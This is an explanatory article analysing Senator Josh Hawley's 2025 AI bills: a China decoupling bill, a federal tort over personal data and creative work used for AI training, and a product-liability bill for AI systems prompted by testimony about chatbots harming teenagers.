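# Josh Hawley's 2025 AI bills on China, personal data, product liability and risk evaluation

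## Hawley's aims and his January 2025 bill to cut AI ties with China

In 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, sponsored or co-led several bills on artificial intelligence (AI). Besides legislation to protect children from chatbot companions, there were four broader bills. One would cut most American AI ties with China, another would let people sue over the use of their data and creative work, a third would apply product liability to AI systems, and a fourth would require federal testing of the most powerful models. None of the four has become law.

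Hawley entered the Senate in 2019 after two years as Missouri's attorney general. According to LegisLetter's *Senator Josh Hawley, Republican from Missouri*, he chairs one subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism and another on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. His complaint against the AI companies is mostly about power. In a September 2025 speech to the National Conservatism Conference, he described two decades of consumer technology as a transfer of power "from us to them" and argued that AI on its present course "only entrenches the power of the people" who already have the most. He also expects AI to put millions of Americans out of work.

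Parts of Hawley's program date back to September 2023, when he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, published a framework for AI legislation. They proposed an independent body to license AI developers and legal liability for harm. They also proposed export controls and sanctions to keep the technology from adversary nations, as Akin Gump noted in *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023).

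In the summer of 2025 Hawley fought a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that House Republicans had put into a budget bill. He told NOTUS that he would do everything he could to kill it. The Senate removed the ban on July 1 by voting 99 to 1 for an amendment from Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Marsha Blackburn, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

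That budget bill needed only a simple majority. An ordinary bill is harder to pass. After it is introduced, it goes to a committee, and most bills never get out. To do so, a bill needs a markup, the meeting at which the committee amends it and votes on it. Ending debate on the Senate floor then usually takes 60 of the 100 senators, and Republicans hold 53 seats in the present Congress. A bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 lapses, and its sponsor has to reintroduce it. Hawley would do so from the minority, since Newsweek, in *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), reported that Republicans are about to lose control of the Senate.

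### What the bill would ban

Hawley introduced the China bill, S. 321, on January 29, 2025. Days earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model roughly as good at reasoning as the best that OpenAI then sold. DeepSeek claimed to have built it for a fraction of the cost, and it published R1's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone could download and run it. American technology stocks plunged. A press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), cited DeepSeek as the occasion for the bill and listed three bans: on trade in AI technology with China, on American companies' AI research in China or with Chinese companies, and on American investment in Chinese AI. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025)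 follows that outline, but its research ban is broader than the press release suggests, and its investment ban is narrower in one important respect.

The trade ban would start 180 days after enactment. It would forbid importing AI technology or intellectual property "developed or produced in the People's Republic of China", as well as exporting any AI technology or intellectual property to China or transferring it within the country. The Commerce Department would have 90 days to write the regulations.

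The bill's reach depends on its definitions, which are very broad. Covered technology is anything that "could be used to contribute to artificial intelligence". The examples range from semiconductors to hard drives and cloud-computing services, and include a "tenor processing unit", presumably a tensor processing unit, a kind of AI chip. The definition of artificial intelligence gives a long list of more conventional descriptions, then adds any other automated "system, software, or process that uses computation" to "make or aid decisions" or "collect data or observations", among other things, which would include a spreadsheet. A court or the Commerce Department might well settle on a narrower reading, but the text offers little basis for one.

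The research ban has no start date of its own, so it would take effect on enactment. A "United States person" (citizens, permanent residents, and American companies and universities) could not intentionally do AI research or development inside China, or anywhere in collaboration with an "entity of concern". That term covers every university, research institute and company organized under Chinese law, along with the Chinese government, the Communist Party and the army. Another clause would forbid passing information about AI research to or from any of them.

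The investment ban, which would start a year after enactment, is narrower than the ban on investing in Chinese AI development described in the press release. It would cover only Chinese firms that work on AI and also meet at least one of three conditions: they assist China's "military-civil fusion" strategy (the policy of turning civilian technology and expertise to military use), help to develop surveillance capabilities, or are "implicated in human rights abuses". Americans could still invest in a Chinese company that made AI software for dentists, for example, if it met none of these conditions. For the firms it covers, the ban would apply to individuals as well as companies, to loans as well as shares, and to holding an interest as well as buying one, so existing investors would have to sell.

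### The penalties, and two people who might face them

Press accounts tended to confuse the bill's penalties. Futurism, for instance, reported that both the 20-year prison term and the $100 million corporate fine applied to importing Chinese technology, but the two penalties belong to different bans.

| Ban | Starts | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Imports and exports | 180 days after enactment | For willful violations, up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine; for others, a civil penalty |
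| Research | On enactment | Fines of up to $100 million for organizations and $1 million for individuals; loss of federal contracts and grants; no federal financial assistance for five years; immigration consequences; no prison term |
| Investment and loans | One year after enactment | The penalties of the law on emergency economic powers, including prison for willful violations |

404 Media reported in *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek* that a person who downloaded the model could face up to 20 years in prison, a million-dollar fine, or both under Hawley's bill, S. 321. TechSpot traced these penalties to section 1760 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and S. 321 would extend them to prohibited imports. It is unclear whether they would ever apply to, for example, a student in Ohio who downloaded DeepSeek's weights seven months after the bill became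 law.

A prosecutor would first have to show that a download is an "importation". The bill takes its definitions of "export", "reexport" and "in-country transfer" from the 2018 Act, under which sending a file abroad can be an export, but the bill does not define "importation". A court could reasonably hold that downloading a file from a server in China counts, because the ban covers intellectual property and cloud services, which are not physical goods. But if the student downloaded the weights from an American website that hosts a copy, it is hard to see what the student brought across the border. The bill also does not forbid using a model that is already in the country, although McGuireWoods, in *Hawley Proposes Bill Limiting American and Chinese Interaction on AI*, described it as prohibiting Americans' use of Chinese AI.

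The prosecutor would also have to prove willfulness, which in export-control cases generally means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. A student who had never heard of the law would not have known this. 404 Media wrote of someone who "knowingly downloads" a Chinese model, which is a lower bar than the one in the bill. The civil penalty is the more realistic danger because it requires no willfulness. The 2018 Act capped it at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The headline therefore describes an extreme case under one possible reading of the bill. It was fair to report that the wording allows that reading, since a drafter could have excluded it in a sentence.

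The bill would clearly cover a professor in California, an American citizen, who writes a paper on image recognition with two colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tsinghua is an entity of concern because it is a university organized under Chinese law, the work is AI research, and the collaboration is intentional. The bill would apply even if they planned to publish everything. The professor could be fined up to $1 million, would forfeit federal grants, and could receive no new ones for five years. The government could also sue for another $1 million plus three times its damages. If the professor's university had knowingly taken part, it could be fined up to $100 million.

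The bill would put a professor with a green card at greater risk because it would add the research offense to the list of aggravated felonies in immigration law. PolicyRisk explains in *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* that noncitizens convicted of the offense could face deportation and lose access to many forms of relief.

The research ban carries no prison term, but the trade ban does, and if the professor emails the paper's code to Beijing, that is very probably an export of AI technology. A professor whose university had circulated a warning about the law would also struggle to plead ignorance. The threat of prison therefore applies more to the professor than to the student in the headlines.

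### The argument over decoupling

Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, made the fullest criticism of the bill in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (2025), an article for the legal site Lawfare. They accept that China's use of AI is a legitimate worry but argue that the bill would damage American AI more than Chinese AI.

Gupta and Reddie base much of their case on open-source software, which programmers around the world write together and anyone may use. PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building neural networks, and NumPy, a basic library for numerical work, both contain code from engineers at Chinese companies and universities. They ask how an American firm could be sure it was importing nothing Chinese when the government still struggles to trace the origins of the software it buys. A few Chinese contributions might not make PyTorch a product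 "developed or produced" in China, but that argument does not cover mmdetection and mmsegmentation, two image-analysis libraries that American companies use heavily and that a Chinese organization, OpenMMLab, created and mainly maintains.

Gupta and Reddie are equally worried about the bill's export provisions. They argue that an American researcher who posts code publicly has exported it if someone at a Chinese company downloads it. A graduate student, unlike perhaps a large company, could not check who was downloading the code. Under National Security Decision Directive 189, a longstanding federal policy, basic research meant for open publication is exempt from export controls, but S. 321 has no such exemption. The Commerce Department might try to write one into its regulations, but the bill doesn't instruct it to, and the Attorney General would be responsible for the research ban.

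They also report that about 19 percent of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author, while 10 percent of Chinese ones have an American co-author, and infer that Americans seek out Chinese partners more often than the reverse. The inference does not follow, because a joint paper counts once for each country, so the two percentages can differ simply because China publishes about twice as many papers. The figures do show that the ban would affect a larger share of American research than of Chinese research, which is awkward for a bill meant to preserve an American lead.

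Gupta and Reddie overstate the bill's reach on two points. They describe the investment ban as a blanket ban on Chinese AI, but it applies a two-part test, and they complain elsewhere that the bill does not define part of the second half, being implicated in human rights abuses. They also write that the bill would make existing collaborations "retroactively" problematic, though nothing in the research ban penalizes work finished before enactment. The bill's text at least partly resolves their question about Chinese students in American laboratories. The research ban covers work with a Chinese national only if that person is working for, or on behalf of, an entity of concern, so it would not cover work with a doctoral student whose only affiliation is with Berkeley. It might cover work with a student who is still finishing a paper with a former laboratory in Shanghai, and the American supervisor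 would be the one at risk.

Hawley warned in his office's press release that "every dollar and gig of data" flowing into Chinese AI would ultimately be used against the United States. He also asked, in a post quoted by the Latin Times, why the country was letting "American tech giants like Microsoft" help China develop DeepSeek and other AI. He gave no evidence in the post that Microsoft had helped DeepSeek, but Microsoft runs a major research laboratory in China. Gupta and Reddie count the laboratory as an American asset because Microsoft owns its inventions, including the Swin Transformer, an influential image-recognition model. A supporter of the bill could reply that the people who made those inventions can still take what they learned to a Chinese employer.

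Others have made the security argument more carefully, though for narrower measures. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, defended limits on investment by arguing that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". IANS, in *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026), quoted the Republican senator Jon Husted as saying that China's strategy has never been to compete, "but to steal and exploit". OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of using the outputs of OpenAI's models.

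The two sides differ most on what openness achieves. Gupta and Reddie point to MindSpore, a Chinese rival to PyTorch that works especially well with Huawei's AI chips. They argue that everyone would have gained if the same engineers had improved PyTorch instead. A supporter of decoupling can draw the opposite lesson, that openness did not keep China dependent, since it was building its own tools while it still had free use of the American ones. That reply is fair, and it lends some support to controls on scarce things such as chips and capital. It supports a ban on joint papers much less, because Chinese engineers could read the results on publication anyway. The bill's definitions would also extend that ban to research on weather forecasting.

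Even a sympathetic government would have struggled to enforce the bill. The Commerce and Justice Department teams that would have monitored compliance in Silicon Valley, Boston and other technology centers were threadbare, according to Gupta and Reddie, and the administration was shrinking the civil service.

### What became of the bill, and what took effect instead

Early reactions were harsh. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told 404 Media that the bill was "a broad attack on the very idea of scientific dialogue" with China about AI. Ben Brooks, a research fellow at Harvard, called it "easily the most aggressive legislative action on AI", according to Futurism. The law firm McGuireWoods observed that the bill was also in tension with the Trump administration's aim of relaxing AI regulation.

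The legislative record shows only that the bill was referred to the Judiciary Committee, of which Hawley is a member, although Futurism reported that the Senate had tabled it within days. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act*, lists no cosponsors. Another tracker, Modern Action, gives the referral as the latest recorded action. On February 3, 2025, five days after introducing the bill, Hawley joined the Democrat Elizabeth Warren in proposing a more modest approach. They wrote to Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for commerce secretary, to urge stronger export controls on the components used to train models such as DeepSeek's.

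Controls of roughly that kind have since expanded. In November 2026 the Commerce Department closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent American AI chips they could not import. Under the new rule, advanced chips need a license if they are for a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presented this as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the effective date as November 19, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says the rule takes effect after 90 days. The rule is narrower than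 S. 321. It covers a specific class of hardware, requires a license where Hawley would impose a ban, and would not affect either the student or the professor.

A Treasury program restricting American investment in Chinese AI, semiconductors and quantum computing took effect on January 2, 2025, four weeks before Hawley introduced his bill. In December 2025 Congress wrote the program into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defense bill, and extended it to more technologies and to countries such as Russia and Iran. The existing rules ban some investments in Chinese AI, depending on the system's purpose or the computing power used to train it, and only require investors to notify the Treasury of others.

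On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed a rule that would prohibit American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). The proposal is stricter than S. 321 in that it would not require a particular military or surveillance use. It is milder in other ways. Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that it would apply only above $50,000 and would exempt many financial investments, including stock purchases. Hawley's bill would have made Americans sell shares they already held in the firms that met its test. The rule is not final, and the Treasury is taking comments until December 7, 2026.

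## The bill to let people sue over the use of their data and creative work

On July 16, 2025, Hawley chaired a subcommittee hearing on how AI companies had obtained the books they train their models on. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Too Big to Prosecute?* (2026), he calls the practice "the largest intellectual property theft in American history". Much of the evidence concerned Meta, which a group of authors was suing. Their lawyer, Maxwell Pritt, testified that the company had taken more than 200 terabytes of pirated books and articles, partly through torrents, a kind of file sharing in which people who download a file often also send copies to others. Hawley displayed messages in which Meta's engineers worried about this. One engineer joked that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right". The novelist David Baldacci said his son had asked ChatGPT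 for a plot in Baldacci's style and within seconds got three pages that drew on nearly every book Baldacci had written.

Four of the five witnesses sided with the authors. The fifth, Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argued that training a model on copyrighted books is often fair use, which permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. He wanted Congress to wait for the courts, which then had 44 such cases before them. "If this isn't infringement, Congress needs to do something," Hawley said. Five days later, he and Blumenthal introduced S. 2367.

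### A new federal tort

The U.S. Senate's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025) would create a federal tort, a wrong other than a breach of contract for which the injured person can sue. Anyone who "appropriates, uses, collects, processes, sells, or otherwise exploits" a person's covered data without "express, prior consent" would be liable to that person.

Covered data means any information that someone could reasonably link to a specific individual, even indirectly. The bill's examples include IP addresses, location data, browsing history and the profiles that companies infer from such data. Covered data also includes any copyrighted work that an individual has made, registered or not. The law firm Miller Canfield's *Senators Introduce Legislation to Curb Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025) points out that authors currently have to register a work before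 they can sue for infringement. The bill would also usually cover people's holiday photographs and Facebook posts, which are usually copyrighted but rarely registered.

Exploitation expressly includes training a generative AI system (one that produces text, images or other media) that its provider sells or otherwise uses. It also includes using such a system to generate a person's covered data, or content that "imitates, replicates, or is substantially derived from" that data. The word "imitates" goes beyond copyright law, which protects an author's expression but not a style or an idea. A machine-written thriller in Baldacci's style that borrowed none of his sentences, characters or detailed plots would probably be lawful today, but under the bill he might be able to sue over it.

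Consent would have to be given beforehand, through a clear, affirmative act that covers the specific use, and the defendant would have to prove it. Consent would be invalid if it was obtained by coercion or deception, or if it was made a condition of a service and the use went beyond what the service reasonably needs. A photo-editing app could require permission to process a customer's pictures, which it needs to edit them, but not permission to train an image generator on them. It could still request that permission with an optional checkbox. If another company were to do the training, a link to a privacy policy would not be enough, and the app would have to name that company in a notice separate from its terms of service and make sure that the customer saw and acknowledged it.

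Miller Canfield noted that the bill has no equivalent rule on links when a company wants the data only for its own use. Some websites treat continuing to browse as agreement to terms behind a link, but doing so is hard to describe as a clear, affirmative act, so the bill's general definition of consent probably excludes it anyway.

Many companies' terms also require customers to settle disputes in private arbitration, or forbid them to join class actions. The bill would void both kinds of clause for claims brought under it, if the customer agreed to them before the dispute arose. It would not override existing state law and would allow states to give people stronger rights, in keeping with Hawley's fight that summer against the moratorium on state AI laws.

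### Who could sue, and whom

The tort in S. 2367 applies to any "person" whose conduct affects interstate commerce, and AI training and generation are only two examples of the exploitation it covers. Nearly every website records its visitors' IP addresses before they can click on anything, so a small shop with a website would be collecting covered data without prior consent. So would a reporter investigating a mayor's finances. The bill has no exemption for journalism, research or small businesses, although the First Amendment would protect much of the reporter's work. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review considered data privacy the bill's primary aim, which fits the text better than most headlines' focus on AI companies.

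The bill would let only individuals sue. TheWrap's *New Congressional Bill Bans AI Companies From Training on Copyrighted Works* reported that companies could sue too, but "individual" in a federal statute ordinarily means a human being. The sponsors' summary, in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025), also describes individuals suing "any person or company". Film studios and record labels would still have to rely on copyright law.

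The bill could disrupt licensing deals that publishers have already made with AI companies. It requires consent from the individual whose data is used, and it defines a covered work by who generated it, not by who owns the copyright. If a newspaper that owns its reporters' articles licensed its archive to OpenAI, each reporter who had not also agreed might have a claim against OpenAI. A court could avoid that result by treating the articles as the newspaper's data, but nothing in the definition supports that reading.

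### The missing words on fair use

The bill does not mention fair use, and lawyers disagree about how it would affect that defense. The law firm Miller Canfield concluded the bill would make it "meaningless". Chris Mammen of the law firm Womble Bond Dickinson, interviewed for AdExchanger's *Sorry, LLMs*, thought the bill was not meant to displace earlier rulings or deny that fair use exists.

Miller Canfield's reading is closer to the text. Fair use is a defense to copyright infringement, but the bill would create a separate wrong, and the only defense it lists is consent. Copyright matters only in deciding whether a work is covered. On this reading, others besides AI companies would also lose the defense. For example, a critic who quoted two lines by a living poet in a review would be using covered data without consent.

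Mammen could still be right. Courts are reluctant to find that one statute has repealed part of another without saying so, and the Supreme Court has treated fair use as one of the safeguards that reconcile copyright with free speech. A judge might decide that Congress would have named the doctrine if it had meant to abolish it. A later draft by Marsha Blackburn does name it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster*, her draft would amend the Copyright Act so that unauthorized AI training "shall not constitute fair use". That would be clearer than S. 2367 and would not affect the critic.

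### What a claim would be worth

A successful plaintiff could recover the greatest of their actual loss, three times the defendant's profits from their data, or $1,000. The court could also award punitive damages and legal fees, and order the defendant to stop. It would be very hard to show how much of a model's profit came from one novel among millions, and a company that is losing money may have no profit to triple, so most successful plaintiffs would probably recover $1,000 under this formula.

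Suppose that, after the bill became law, a company trained a new model on the work of 500,000 authors without asking them, and the authors won a class action. The minimum award would be $1,000 for each author, or $500 million in total. That is a third of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, agreed to pay in 2025 to settle a class action over pirated books.

The settlement covers 482,460 works, and people filed claims for 440,490 of them. The payment after fees and expenses is about $3,127 per claimed work, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). If the publishing contract is still in force, the publisher normally takes half, which leaves the author about $1,564, more than the bill's $1,000 minimum. An author with ten such books would get nearly 16 times the bill's minimum, which appears to be set per person rather than per book. A novelist who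 never registered a copyright would do better under the bill, since the settlement excludes unregistered books.

The minimum matters far more for personal data. A class of 100 million people whose names or posts had gone into a training set would be owed at least $100 billion. Few companies would want to risk such an award, even though a court might well reduce it. The judge who approved the Anthropic settlement cited the constitutional limits on huge aggregate damages as a reason to settle, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

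The bill would probably do little about the training Hawley denounced at the hearing, because it has no retroactive clause and courts presume that new liability applies only to later conduct. Baldacci could sue if a company used his books again, or if its model kept producing imitations of them.

### The reception

The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, welcomed the bill and urged Congress to pass it quickly. It argued that models trained on pirated books now generate books that compete with the originals. According to the Guild's *Authors Go to Washington*, the Guild was still lobbying for the bill in May 2026, when Baldacci and others took it and several related proposals to twelve congressional offices, including Hawley's.

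Industry's main objection was cost. Most large training sets contain personal details, so developers would have to clean them thoroughly or pay for licenses, and some companies warned that this would slow American AI. According to Biometric Update's *Senators move to block unauthorized use of PII in AI models*, the sponsors answered that they wanted AI to develop without overriding people's control of their own information. This answer states their priorities but doesn't address the cost.

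Pritt gave a better answer at the hearing, at least for books. He argued that companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on talent and data centers can afford to pay authors, and that Meta hardly tried to license books, assigning two people to the task part-time before it turned to piracy. Licensing books is feasible because a publisher can often license thousands at once, but no developer can get permission from every person who appears on a few billion web pages. It would have to trace all of them or delete every reference to them, and a model trained without any information about identifiable people would lack facts such as who won the last election.

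Lee cited the White House adviser David Sacks, who had said that the United States would lose the race with China if AI training could not be fair use. Hawley replied that the gains would go to "certain multinational corporations" while American authors bore the loss. He was right that a national interest in AI does not settle who should pay for it, but he did not say what would happen if Chinese developers kept training on the same books without paying. Another witness, Michael Smith of Carnegie Mellon University, drew some reassurance from the case of Napster, the early music-sharing service. He thought it hard to imagine Spotify or Netflix existing today if the courts had let Napster carry on. But Napster's rivals had to obey the same law, and Chinese developers might not.

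Others wanted Congress to wait. The technology-industry group Chamber of Progress, in *TRAIN Act Could Derail AI Innovation*, objected to new rules for "what may prove perfectly legal conduct". It was criticizing the TRAIN Act, a milder bill that Hawley also came to support, which would let copyright holders find out whether a developer had used their work. The argument is weak against S. 2367, because its sponsors want to change the law however the courts interpret it. Congress wrote fair use into the Copyright Act in 1976 and can amend it.

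The administration sided with the companies. Trump said in July 2025 that a successful AI program could not be expected to pay for every article and book it learned from. *Fair use or free ride* (Fiddler and Zweifel-Keegan), published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicted an "uphill climb" for a bill that would expose developers to so many private lawsuits. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to do anything that would influence the courts on fair use. In September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI's defense, according to *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026).

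The Senate referred S. 2367 to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. Both sponsors sit on that committee, but Congress Docket's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act*, an unofficial tracker, lists no later action. Senator Marsha Blackburn later included a similar right to sue over AI training in a broad legislative plan, described in her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

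### What the courts decided meanwhile

Two federal judges in California ruled on fair use in June 2025, weeks before the hearing. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. In the authors' case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that training Claude on their books was fair use because it served a very different purpose from the books and the authors had not alleged that Claude reproduced their work. According to IAPP, he also allowed the company to scan printed books it had bought. He did not extend fair use to the pirated copies it kept in a central library.

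Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on training as well, but he was more worried that models could harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if those works copied none of the originals. S. 2367 would make both rulings on training largely irrelevant. Hawley's hearing was about piracy, but his bill would require each author's consent even if a company had bought every book.

Alsup's ruling on the pirated copies led to the Anthropic settlement. A judge gave it final approval on July 20, 2026. Authors gave up only their claims over Anthropic's past acquisition and copying of the listed books. The Authors Guild stresses that they can still sue over anything Claude produces and over future conduct. By early September, law firms had filed two appeals over fees, and a class member had filed a third, objecting to the exclusion of unregistered books, among other things. Writer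 Beware warned that the third appeal might delay the payments.

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the AI developer ROSS Intelligence, according to The Rio Times in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). ROSS had used case summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a competing search tool, and the court held that this was not fair use. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, leaving open whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, could not have brought the case under Hawley's bill because it is a company, but the editors who wrote the summaries perhaps could have.

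## The bill to make AI companies liable for defective products

In mid-September 2025, Hawley chaired a hearing at which three parents described how chatbots had harmed their children. Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine had each lost a teenage son to suicide. Garcia's son had grown attached to a character on Character.AI, an app that offers artificial companions, and Raine's son had confided in ChatGPT. The third parent, who testified anonymously, said that her son had begun to harm himself after using Character.AI. She said that when she sued, the company tried to force her into private arbitration under terms that her son had accepted at 15 and that capped its liability at $100.

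Dick Durbin of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, previewed a bill at the hearing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. He introduced it on September 29 as S. 2937, the AI LEAD Act, with Hawley as its first cosponsor. Hawley pointed out in his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and asked, "Why should AI be treated any differently?"

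### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability law holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defects in their products. It is mostly state law, and judges developed it for physical goods. American courts have never settled whether software counts as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on a published guide. The court held that the ideas in a book were not a product, but it accepted that aeronautical charts were and suggested that faulty software might be too. The ruling leaves the status of chatbots unclear, because they have something in common with both books and charts.

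The judge in Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI made a similar distinction in May 2025. She let the product claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) would remove the doubt by making every AI system a product under federal law. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm that defends companies in such cases, sets out the bill's definition in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The definition covers any software that can make or facilitate predictions, recommendations or decisions by algorithmic or computational methods, "whether dynamic or static". This includes chatbots, but also navigation apps and a bank's credit-scoring formula.

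Barnes & Thornburg also concludes that the bill would stop AI companies from claiming immunity under Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. That is probably right for a chatbot's own words, but the bill's liability provisions don't mention Section 230, and a company would certainly raise it as a defense.

### Four routes to liability

Suppose the bill is law and a small American firm sells a companion app built on a large developer's model. The firm has given the model an affectionate personality and set it to keep conversations going. A 15-year-old boy with epilepsy talks to it every night. It tells him his medicine is dulling his mind and his parents would not understand. He stops taking the medicine and has a seizure that leaves him with a brain injury.

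His parents could sue on any of four grounds. For each, they would have to show that their version of events was more likely true than not, and that the developer's failure or the product's defect was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the injury.

The first is careless design. The parents would have to prove that the firm failed to take reasonable care and that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk. A filter that recognizes talk of prescription drugs and refers the user to a doctor might qualify, especially if rival apps already had one. The parents would not have to prove that an alternative existed if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Lawyers' usual example is the exploding cigar, which can't be made safe because its purpose is to explode. An app deliberately built to turn children against their doctors would be comparable,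 but a badly supervised companion app probably would not.

Because it is hard to prove what went wrong inside a neural network, the bill would let a court infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one and was not solely the result of other causes. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gave the parallel of a driverless car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault without examining the software. The boy's parents would have the transcripts, which are usually better evidence than a wrecked car. The firm would answer that teenagers often stop taking medicine for other reasons. That might persuade a jury, but it would not defeat the inference if the app also contributed.

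If the firm broke a product-safety law, the app would automatically count as defective, but only for the risks that law was meant to reduce. California, for example, requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors to take breaks. A violation of that rule would help a family whose child had stopped sleeping more than it would help this one. Obeying every applicable rule would count in the firm's favor but would not be enough to clear it.

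The second route is to claim inadequate warning. The parents would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it, when the app left its control. Developers need not warn of open and obvious risks, and this one would argue that everyone knows a chatbot is not a doctor. But the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18. Barnes & Thornburg tell clients that the defense is "unavailable" against minors, which slightly overstates the rule, because the developer could try to rebut the presumption by showing that this boy understood the danger.

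The third route is breach of an express warranty. If the firm had promised on its app store page that the companion was safe for teenagers, the parents could base their claim on that promise without proving that the firm was careless.

The fourth route is strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm from a defect however careful it was. The parents would have to show that the app was "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when the firm distributed it, whether the boy used it properly or misused it in a foreseeable way. It is surely foreseeable that a 15-year-old would claim to be 18. This route would change the law most. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful.

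A drafting problem makes it uncertain how much the bill would change. The bill places the alternative-design test and the inference of a defect under the claim for careless design. Read literally, it would let the parents drop that claim and plead strict liability alone, without ever proposing a safer design. The developers would reply that Congress cannot have meant to require this extra proof only from people who can prove carelessness.

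The two halves seem to come from different periods of American tort law. The phrase about an unreasonably dangerous condition dates from an influential summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1965. The alternative-design test comes from the 1998 version, which largely replaced the older approach to design defects. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the drafters also worked partly from a more business-friendly model act by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a network of mostly conservative state legislators and companies.

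### The small firm, the large developer and the fine print

The bill distinguishes developers, who design, code, produce, own or substantially modify an AI system, from deployers, who use or operate one. A school that licensed the companion app for its pupils would be a deployer. The school would not be liable merely for using the app, and a court would have to dismiss it from the case on request if the developer was also being sued and could pay. It would be liable as a developer only if it had substantially modified the app or intentionally misused it.

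The small firm is in a weaker position. It designed and owns the app, so it is the app's developer as well as a deployer of the underlying model. Its liability for the model would depend largely on what the large developer had permitted. Barnes & Thornburg describe a substantial modification as a deliberate change to a product's purpose, function or design that the developer has not authorized. If the large developer's terms forbade companion apps for minors, the small firm would probably be liable for the model as well as the app. If the large developer had sought companion start-ups as customers, the use would count as intended, and the parents could argue that the model itself was defective because any customer could remove its medical safeguards.

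If both companies contributed to the harm, the bill would make each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" it caused. That wording is contradictory, because joint and several liability ordinarily lets the victim collect the whole sum from either defendant, not just the portion that defendant caused. The difference would matter a great deal to the parents if the firm had no money.

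The firm could not rely on its terms of service, because the bill would make unenforceable any clause that waives a right, "proscribes any forum or procedure" or unreasonably limits liability, such as a $100 cap. An arbitration clause should also be unenforceable, because it keeps the customer out of court. But the bill never uses the word "arbitration", and the Supreme Court tends to enforce such clauses unless Congress has clearly overridden them, as it would by passing S. 2367. The large developer also could not use its contract with the firm to escape liability.

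The parents could sue in federal court on the boy's behalf, alone or as part of a class, for damages, legal fees and an order to change the product. Their state's attorney general and the U.S. Attorney General could also sue, but only the U.S. Attorney General could seek civil penalties. Companies could not sue, although the bill's headings refer to "harm to business or consumer" and its findings express concern for small businesses.

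A claimant would have four years to sue from the time they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. The four years would not run while the claimant was under a legal disability, which in this area of law normally includes being a minor, so the boy could probably sue until he turned 22. The bill would leave stronger state laws in place, as S. 2367 would.

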